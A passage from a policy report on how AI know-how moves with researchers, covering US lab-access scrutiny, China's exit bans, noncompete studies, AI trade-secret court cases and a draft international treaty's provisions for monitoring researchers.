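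Two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, wrote again in June with figures for fiscal year 2025. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that they counted about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments, 2,100 jobs, and more than 5,000 occasions on which Chinese nationals used laboratory facilities, in person or remotely. Adding these numbers together wouldn't give the number of people, because one person could hold a job and use a facility several times. The assignments and jobs come to about 3,400, which is close to the previous year's figure if the categories match.

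The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025, would restrict laboratory access for nationals of countries that the United States regards as adversaries. Its sponsors argue that vetting can't work because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. But that argument applies equally to every Chinese citizen, whether she studies battery chemistry or has access to restricted designs, so a laboratory can't use it to decide which jobs are dangerous.

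Better evidence for the senators' concern comes from *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider, which sells security research to businesses and governments. The report identified 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021, 15 of them former permanent staff. Some went on to work on missiles, submarines and other military technology. These returns are examples of route A, and they averaged about five a year. The report doesn't establish what the scientists learned at Los Alamos, or how much later China would have had the technology without them.

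A ban at the national laboratories would also not cover most frontier AI work. The laboratories have very large scientific computers, but private companies train the leading models and hold the methods for training them. An engineer turned away by Los Alamos could still apply to one of those companies.

### When firms can't get the visa

Economist Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) uses two natural experiments to study what American multinationals did when they couldn't get enough H-1B visas. In 2004 the yearly cap on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt firms that relied heavily on the visa much more than similar firms that didn't. Later in the decade, so many firms applied that the government held lotteries, so chance determined which firms lost workers.

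Firms that lost visas responded by hiring abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China. For each visa lost, they added about 0.4 jobs at their foreign offices, and the most international firms added about 0.9. The effect was concentrated in research-intensive work.

The study shows that a firm can move work to where the workers are, but it doesn't trace anyone's knowledge across a border, because the new employees aren't necessarily the people who were refused visas. For a frontier state, an office in Beijing may be worse than what the visa refusal was meant to prevent, since the staff would learn the company's methods while living in the country the rule was supposed to keep those methods from reaching. A frontier laboratory has more reason than an ordinary software firm to keep its secrets in one building, so it might leave the job unfilled or move it to Canada.

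### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to catch people stealing trade secrets for China, but prosecutors also charged many academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs on grant forms. In MIT Technology Review's database of 77 cases, 130 of the 148 defendants (88%) were of Chinese heritage. By December 2021, only 40 defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, although many cases were still open.

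Some of the academic cases ended without convictions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Federal agents followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate didn't take up the bill.

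For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the initiative's last months. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An association of Asian American scholars circulated the survey, so frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Thinking about leaving is also much more common than leaving, as Sheehan and Zhuang's data on a hundred researchers showed.

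The same study used publication records to count actual departures. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left in 2010, compared with about 2,600 in 2021. The share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 430 moves to China in 2010 and 1,750 in 2021, a fourfold increase. Departures sped up after the initiative began in 2018, but the number of Chinese scientists in America was also growing and Chinese universities were offering better jobs, so the initiative caused only part of the increase.

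Researchers who stayed may have become less productive. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 113,000 life scientists during a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues fell behind in productivity compared with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The comparison is useful because both groups had foreign partners, but investigators were interested only in the Chinese ones.

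### Where the students went instead

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) finds that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. Tension with the United States therefore sent many of them to Britain, Canada or Australia, which weakens the common claim that China gains every student America loses. However, the study ends before Proclamation 10043, which bars graduates of particular Chinese universities, some of whom Britain may also refuse.

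The fall in Chinese enrolment at American universities is weaker evidence about the effects of policy than it looks. According to Open Doors, a yearly survey by the Institute of International Education, the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 372,500 in 2019–20 to 277,400 in 2023–24 and 265,900 a year later. Between 2019–20 and 2023–24, undergraduate numbers fell by 41% and graduate numbers by only 10%. Proclamation 10043 exempts undergraduates, so it can't explain most of the decline. The pandemic, the cost of an American degree and parents' worries about safety probably explain more.

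### Whether screening stopped transfers

No public record shows how many transfers American screening has prevented. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) provides some of the best evidence that cutting contact can hurt the other country. It finds that after 2018, researchers in China who had worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality, as measured by citations, and worked with weaker co-authors. The effect was strongest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

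Flynn and colleagues, however, found no effect on the average productivity of researchers in China, although those researchers cited American work less. Both results can be right, because losing a colleague who answers questions is worse than reading fewer of her country's papers, as one would expect from the older studies of laser builders.

The timing of a control matters at least as much as its strictness. Refusing a visa to a 22-year-old keeps her from learning anything in an American laboratory that she could take abroad, but she still becomes a researcher, perhaps at Tsinghua University. She could then join a company like DeepSeek, where more than half the paper authors whose careers could be traced had never worked outside China. A prosecutor who frightens a 45-year-old professor into leaving sends twenty years of American experience abroad. The United States did this in an extreme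 form when it expelled Qian Xuesen.

Screening students on entry seems to reduce the knowledge people take home and to increase the number who train at home. Pressure on established scientists probably increases both. If China promised to forgo frontier AI, the United States would have good reason to make its Chinese-born laboratory staff feel secure, because most of those who stay never take their knowledge home.

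### China's controls on leaving

China's controls have grown quickly since 2025, but only one of them has a published legal text.

| When | Measure | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials advise leading AI figures not to visit the United States | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus may not leave China | Press report citing three unnamed people |
| Reported May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval for foreign travel | Press report citing unnamed people |
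| From 15 September 2026 | Ministries may ban the exit of people who break technology-export rules | Official text |
| Reported September 2026 | Some of these people's spouses and children also need approval | Press report citing unnamed people |

China's 2025 advice stopped short of a ban. Officials were reportedly worried about data leaks, technology theft and American companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

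The reported 2026 measures are stronger. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, says some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need permission to go abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to tell the authorities about their plans. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending this to private companies is unusual. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority alone.

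In September, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to some families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips. Officials had told several people about this requirement, but it was unclear whether it applied to the family of everyone on the list.

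Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions. The accounts are detailed and consistent, but they come from the same news agency, so the second only weakly confirms the first. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse requests.

### What the published rules allow

On 22 July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841 on exit and entry. The official Chinese text has 19 articles, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the first seven into English. Most of the order covers matters such as forged documents, travel warnings and visa agents.

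Article 4 sets out three grounds for an exit ban. People can be banned for six months to three years if they have served administrative detention for visa fraud or illegal border crossing, or if they broke the law abroad in ways that endangered national security and interests. The ground that matters for AI covers citizens who break rules such as those on export control or technology trade and may thereby endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another central department can stop them from leaving, and this is the only ground for which the article sets no maximum length.

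Article 6 requires the authority to tell the person in writing why it has imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer might therefore learn of her ban at the airport, with no explanation.

In a Q&A published by People's Daily, officials said the order responded to people who left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official English summary, omits the technology transfers and mentions only that the order "refines restrictive measures".

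The order is narrower than the reported approval system. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), says that it creates no general system of exit approval and that a person's job or employer isn't enough for a ban. The person must have broken a rule, and being a valuable engineer at DeepSeek doesn't break one, so Article 4 can't be the basis for making all of its engineers ask permission. The basis may be the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, which already let central departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security. The two Bloomberg reports don't name a legal basis, and the second treats the order as a separate matter.

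Article 4's reach will depend on which technologies need an export licence. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* found no official guidance on how ministries would apply the article after it took effect. Then on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding frontier AI to its list of controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, have at least two trillion parameters (weights), or rank among the world's top ten. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four had reached the size threshold.

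The draft would require licences for unpublished training methods as well as for weights. American export law restricts them only for particular uses and buyers. If the ministry adopts the draft, an engineer who takes an unpublished training method to a job in Singapore without a licence could meet Article 4's first condition. A ban would still require a finding that she might endanger industrial or technological security, but a ministry that can keep its reasons secret could easily make that finding.

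### The Manus case

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It started in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for about $2 billion, and the Chinese government began reviewing the purchase in January 2026.

In March China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times account reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Nobody had charged them with anything. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* adds that they could travel within China and that Reuters couldn't immediately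 verify the report.

In April China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By August the founders and most of the earlier investors were arranging to buy the company back at about the same price. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, also based on the Financial Times, reports that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban once the buyback was complete, and that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon.

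The exit ban on Manus's founders probably gave officials leverage over the sale, although the order to Meta might have been enough. It didn't bring the engineers back to China, since Manus was to stay in Singapore. It also worked only because the founders came when summoned. Other Chinese founders abroad have now seen what can happen after such a meeting, and some may refuse to attend one.

### What an exit ban would do to an agreement

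China's controls are meant to keep know-how from a rival while China builds frontier AI itself. If a state that had agreed to forgo frontier AI used the same controls, it would close route B but might keep many more people at home for route C.

Suppose a forgoing state has 1,000 people who could help run a frontier project, and a tenth of those remaining would emigrate each year. Without a ban, about 590 would be left after five years, ignoring new graduates. With a fully effective ban, all 1,000 would be. If only 20 of the 410 emigrants would have joined a project outside the agreement, the ban would have stopped those 20 by keeping 390 other people available for route C. (The numbers are invented, but the lopsidedness isn't far-fetched, since most emigrants would take ordinary jobs in countries that either belonged to the agreement or already had plenty of AI engineers.)

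An exit ban doesn't necessarily keep a team working together. The Soviet Union refused to let many Jewish scientists emigrate, often saying that they knew secrets, and many lost their jobs after applying to leave. A physicist who spends eight years as a lift operator is still in the country but can no longer contribute much to its laboratories. But governments usually keep employing people they consider strategic assets, which makes the problem on route C worse.

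Exit bans can also discourage people from coming back. A Chinese engineer in California who might have returned to Hangzhou for a few years has to consider that she may not be able to leave again, and that her husband and children may need permission too. That would reduce the flow on route A, but it would also separate families. Bloomberg's reports also raise the possibility that ambitious engineers will leave earlier in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. They would take less knowledge with them but would be gone for longer.

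### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. China signed the covenant in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. A state may limit this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. A treaty to prevent the spread of dangerous AI would give a government a plausible security reason for such a limit.

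The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, read this exception narrowly in 1999. It said that restrictions must be proportionate and as mild as possible, and that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets fails this test. An engineer who knows how to train a large model but has no intention of helping anyone break an agreement is in much the same position.

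The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case in 2006. Because Bartik, a former rocket engineer, had once had access to secrets, Russia had refused for years to let him go abroad, even to visit his sick father in Germany. The court found that Russia had violated his right to leave, noting that he could pass on what he knew in many ways without travelling. That reasoning is strong for a written training recipe but weaker for tacit knowledge.

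Restrictions on relatives are even harder to justify, because a spouse usually has no secret knowledge to protect. Officials may want the family at home so that the researcher comes back. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* reports that in June 2026 China promised in its human rights plan to "prevent and rectify" unlawful limits on the movement of relatives of people involved in crimes. That promise doesn't cover the wives and children of AI executives, since nobody has accused the executives of a crime.

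An exit ban would also make cheating harder to discover. In 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists outside Iraq and to bring their families out with them, because the scientists might not speak freely at home. No such interviews took place before the invasion the following March. An AI researcher who knew about a secret training run would face the same danger if she spoke at home, and a government that could stop her and her children from leaving could probably keep her quiet.

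## Studies of noncompetes and court records of AI trade-secret cases

Companies have milder ways to hold on to know-how than a government's exit ban, mostly through the contracts that engineers sign when they join. These contracts may require an engineer who resigns to wait before joining a rival, keep what she learned confidential, or both.

### What each restriction forbids

| Restriction | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
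|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Working for a rival, even if the person reveals nothing | The former employer | Usually months; at most two years in China |
| Paid leave before joining a rival ("garden leave") | Starting the new job while still on the old payroll | The employer, which has to keep paying | Usually three to twelve months |
| Confidentiality terms | Revealing or using the employer's confidential information | The former employer | Often years |
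| Trade-secret law | Taking, revealing or using a secret by improper means | The owner, by suing; in the United States, prosecutors too | As long as the information stays secret |

Noncompetes and paid leave restrict where a researcher works, so they keep her tacit knowledge from a rival without anyone having to describe it. Under the other two, she can take the job, but a court may later have to decide which parts of her knowledge were secret.

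California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompetes since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also declared them void regardless of where the employee signed them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a person in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Accepting this theory would in effect restore noncompetes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so many frontier researchers can resign and join a rival immediately.

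English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind held some departing staff to six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers to year-long ones, in some cases on full pay. In November 2025, the British government began consulting on limiting noncompetes, with a ban among the options.

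Chinese law allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer has to pay monthly compensation while the restriction lasts, usually less than the old salary. ByteDance and other large technology companies use noncompetes, so an engineer may find it harder to change jobs within Beijing than within San Francisco.

American federal policy is unlikely to narrow the gap soon. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a ban on nearly all noncompetes. It expected the ban to affect about 18% of American workers, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Strategy On Noncompetes*. A Texas court blocked the ban that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule in February 2026. It now acts against individual employers instead, and Kapsak (2026),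 in *FTC Emphasizes Case-By-Case Approach In Workshop On Noncompete Agreements*, reports no sign of a new national rule.

The first settlement under this approach freed nearly 1,800 employees of a pet-cremation business from their noncompetes. But National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Employer to End Blanket Noncompete Agreements* notes that the settlement excluded senior employees with equity. Leading AI researchers usually have equity, so a similar settlement with an AI company might not cover them.

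### Michigan's accident and Hawaii's ban

Michigan banned noncompetes from 1905 until 1985, when its legislature passed a new competition law that repealed the ban. The repeal was apparently unintentional, since the official analyses of the bill never mentioned noncompetes. Employers could suddenly enforce noncompetes, and the reasons for the change were unrelated to how often inventors were changing jobs.

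*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) studies what happened after Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on enforcing noncompetes in 1985. The study tracked inventors through patents, counting a move when someone's next patent belonged to a different company. It compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still didn't enforce noncompetes, adjusting for the car industry's troubles. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was larger for people with narrow technical specialities or skills particular to their firm, which describes many engineers in frontier laboratories. The method misses anyone who changed jobs and never patented again.

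Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) finds that their mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii has a small technology industry and no neighbouring state to commute to, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the increase in mobility was similar in size to the decrease that enforcing noncompetes caused in Michigan.

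Both effects are modest. Sheehan and Zhuang's data imply a rate of return to China of 1.7% a year, and an 8% drop in returns would lower that to about 1.6%. Noncompetes might have a larger effect on a particular move, because a company can choose to enforce them against the few people it most wants to keep from a rival.

*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) also studies Michigan and finds that enforcing noncompetes led inventors to move to states that didn't enforce them. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated most and had the most influential patents. *Locked In?* also uses job records from 30 states and finds that technology workers were more likely to leave states with stricter enforcement, though this is a comparison between states, not an experiment.

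An AI researcher who leaves London for California to escape a noncompete has moved from one frontier state to another, which has little effect on an agreement. But if a state outside the agreement doesn't enforce the noncompete, the noncompete could push researchers onto route B.

### How AI workers move between companies

The Michigan inventors worked long before today's AI industry. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It identifies AI jobs by keywords and builds separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

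The top tenth of hiring firms hired 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, on average only 73% of the firms most central to AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other kinds of work. A firm can therefore rise quickly by hiring from well-placed rivals, and an inspector who watched only last year's leading firms would miss some of the current ones.

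Firms that rose sharply in the AI network were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that hadn't (95% interval roughly 1% to 21%). New staff may have brought valuable knowledge, or good prospects may have attracted both staff and investors. Li and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and their financial data don't measure what anyone learned.

The study also omits the moves most relevant to this report, because it covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic for those years, and only moves within one of the three regions. It would not include an engineer who left Google for a laboratory in Hangzhou.

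### What Linwei Ding copied

Court records show in more detail what individuals take. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. The deemed-export rule therefore didn't restrict what Google could show him when he began copying files in May 2022.

He uploaded confidential files to a personal account over about a year, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. Prosecutors have variously put the amount at more than 500 files, more than 1,000 files and more than 2,000 pages. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a notes application and converted it to PDF files, and Google noticed only after he uploaded more in December 2023, a year and a half after he began.

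The stolen material covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). It is mainly knowledge of how to build a training cluster, which would matter most to a state that had decided to break a compute cap.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* cited "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to replicate and upgrade the platform. Engineers may usually take such experience to a new job, but Ding also had the files, which he had no right to take.

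A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. The judge ruled that the evidence couldn't show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, but they didn't require proof that anyone in China had built anything with the files.

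Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one day less than a year in total, followed by two years' supervision (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The judge thought the usual range of zero to six months too lenient for such a brazen theft. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can pressure companies that an American criminal court would struggle to reach.

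### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses him of breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. It alleges that he uploaded its entire code base to a personal account, but no court has made a final finding on that.

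Five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The order required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer had accepted that the judge would issue an order but worried about self-incrimination because there was also a criminal investigation.

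For a few weeks, the order worked much like a noncompete, in a state that doesn't allow noncompetes. But it depended on the files, whose removal a specialist can confirm by searching a laptop. Nobody can check an engineer's memory that way. The order also forbade Li to use or disclose confidential information, which could include secrets he remembered, but xAI would have had great trouble detecting a breach. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, any conditions a court puts on a new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

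OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. Beck Reed Riden points out that this helped xAI's case against Li but hurt its separate lawsuit against OpenAI, since someone who never worked at OpenAI couldn't have used xAI's trade secrets there.

The second lawsuit concerned eight people who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) gives Judge Lin's tentative views on each of the eight. One engineer had allegedly copied source code to his own device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer. Even if that was true, she wrote, it didn't show that he had used the code after joining OpenAI. Otherwise a company could face a lawsuit whenever a new employee turned out to have taken something without the company's knowledge.

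The judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She wrote in her order, quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had none against OpenAI. She dismissed the amended version for good on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* adds that xAI hadn't shown that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

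Employers sometimes win such cases. In April 2026 another California judge, also ruling before any trial, ordered an AI data company not to use confidential information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring a rival's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

Proving that a developer used another company's trade secrets is especially hard in AI, because borrowed settings or code can't be seen in the finished model. Beck Reed Riden describe a 2019 case between two self-driving car companies that got around this problem with evidence about timing. An expert testified that the newer company couldn't have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks since a former employee of the older one had left. Inspectors could reason the same way about a state that had agreed to forgo frontier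 AI but whose models improved implausibly fast. But they would have to rule out published papers and distillation as explanations, and they still might not know which person had helped.

Court records show that some departing employees copy files, and that others allegedly do so when moving between American companies. The records are least informative about engineers who take only what they remember, because they leave no downloads for an employer to find.

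### Whether companies could enforce a state's promise

Employers enforce these terms to protect their business, which may have little to do with the purpose of an agreement to forgo frontier AI. Google might sue an engineer who joins OpenAI but ignore one who becomes a professor in Hangzhou, since a university may not count as a competitor. A company may also drop a claim in return for money or a commercial deal.

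Relying on employers in a state that has given up frontier AI would be even less promising. A company that has stopped frontier work has less reason to pay its former staff to stay away from foreign laboratories, and it may have closed.

Noncompetes are even harder to enforce across borders. A Chinese court has no duty to enforce an English order against an engineer who has returned to Beijing, and a California court would refuse on principle to enforce her noncompete if she moved there instead. Her old employer could stop paying her or try to recover a bonus, but a new employer with enough money could compensate her.

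All the waiting periods also end within two years, while an agreement might need to last for decades. The best argument for them is that some know-how goes stale so fast that a year's delay removes much of its value. In the earlier example, an engineer who goes straight home with twelve months of better methods brings a threefold gain. After six months' leave, she brings a gain of about 1.7 times, because her new colleagues have made half the progress without her. After twelve months, she brings almost no gain from those methods.

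Each later returnee would bring newer methods, but those would also arrive a year late, so the forgoing state would stay behind for as long as the rule held. Skill at repairing large training runs would keep its value much better. If that skill stays useful for three to five years, a year's leave uses up only a fifth to a third of that time. If the team at home is only four months behind, most of a twelve-month leave achieves nothing.

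Paid leave could be affordable. At a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, where a tenth leave each year and keeping each of them idle costs $1 million, paid leave would cost $100 million a year. Paying only the people who return to one country would cost far less, but it would single them out by nationality, as the unlawful Dutch ban on Iranian students did. A rule for everyone would also delay many harmless moves between frontier laboratories.

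A frontier state could write such a leave into law, so that it didn't depend on the employer's wishes, and a forgoing state could promise that its courts and companies would respect it. Agreeing would cause little loss to a government that meant to keep its word, since it would have no frontier project for the engineer to join, but a government that planned to cheat could secretly put her to work within a week of her arrival.

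## Draft AI agreements and their provisions for researchers

An agreement between states can't rely on noncompetes, so it would need its own rules for researchers. The most complete set published so far seems to be in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI believes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon.

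### A draft treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

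Both leading states would stop developing frontier AI, so no legal frontier laboratories would remain for researchers to return from. But thousands of people would still know how to build it, and many would lose their jobs when the agreement took effect.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. A technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. States must also not support prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or in several other ways. The list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

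The ban on teaching matters most for a returnee who becomes a professor, since a compute cap alone wouldn't restrict what she teaches. Article VIII would bar her from teaching prohibited research, but it doesn't specify whether that includes a method a frontier laboratory was already using before the agreement. A separate rule would close part of this gap by limiting training runs above 10^22 operations to techniques on an approved list. Even if she explained an unlisted method, nobody could legally use it in a run that large.

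Under Article IX, each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted research and punishes violations. International checks could include interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring the "employment status" of people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group essential to frontier work is probably in the hundreds.

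Article X protects whistleblowers by cancelling any contract term that would silence them, forbidding retaliation such as dismissal or restrictions on their movement, and offering asylum to them and their families. The technical body may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when "strictly necessary", but another paragraph of the same article requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret project in China, her own government might therefore learn her name. A real treaty would have to resolve this conflict, which Article X does not do.

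Articles VIII to X also contain no general rule on emigration or travel, and Article IX sets no end date for monitoring former researchers. A state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but the withdrawal article doesn't mention its trained researchers. Article XII allows military action against AI hardware and facilities as a last resort. It neither lists scientists as targets nor expressly protects them. After the killings in Iran, researchers would have good reason to want explicit protection.

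Official texts provide much less for researchers. The US-China dialogue has not covered them so far. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the dialogue's planned warning channel is for serious incidents, and 20 engineers changing jobs would be unlikely to count as one. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

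Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different law on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would place independent evaluators inside AI companies and give them "employee-like access". They would mainly assess models, but they would also learn who does what at each company, which a headcount doesn't show.

### Checking compliance through people

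In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher) still left for future research the question of what besides compute and security could be used to control AI development. A year later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) listed 28 possible mechanisms for verifying limits on research, several of which depend on people talking.

Large projects are hard to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 94% with 287 people and about 18% with 20. The real chances could be lower, because a government would pick people it trusted and monitor them.

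Protected reporting therefore works best against large projects, and it is one of the least intrusive methods. Scher suggests copying an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty breach might not produce fines to share, so member states might have to fund the rewards. The money would also attract some false reports, and an employee with a grudge could get a harmless colleague investigated.

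Interviews can expose a violation by accident, for example if two people give different accounts of the same project. The MIRI draft allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret project in front of an official from their own government. An honest engineer might also seem evasive because she was protecting her employer's trade secrets, though keeping the questions within an agreed scope would help. Scher's catalogue includes research into better lie detection, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend it because of the potential for abuse. Declining seems wiser, since a government could use the technology on dissidents.

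Scher also expects high-risk organisations and researchers to declare themselves to inspectors. A list of declared staff would show which teams had all the skills for a frontier training run, and inspectors could look into anyone they found working who wasn't on it. Most omissions would be innocent, such as a contractor or someone who had started the week before. The list would be dangerous, because recruiters, spies and people planning to harm scientists would want it.

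Monitoring job moves would keep such a list current. It could reveal that a dozen specialists had left for the same obscure institute in one month, though a layoff or a new start-up can produce the same pattern. However, an international body would be following researchers' careers, perhaps for decades. Some students would avoid the field for that reason, including some who might have worked on making AI safer.

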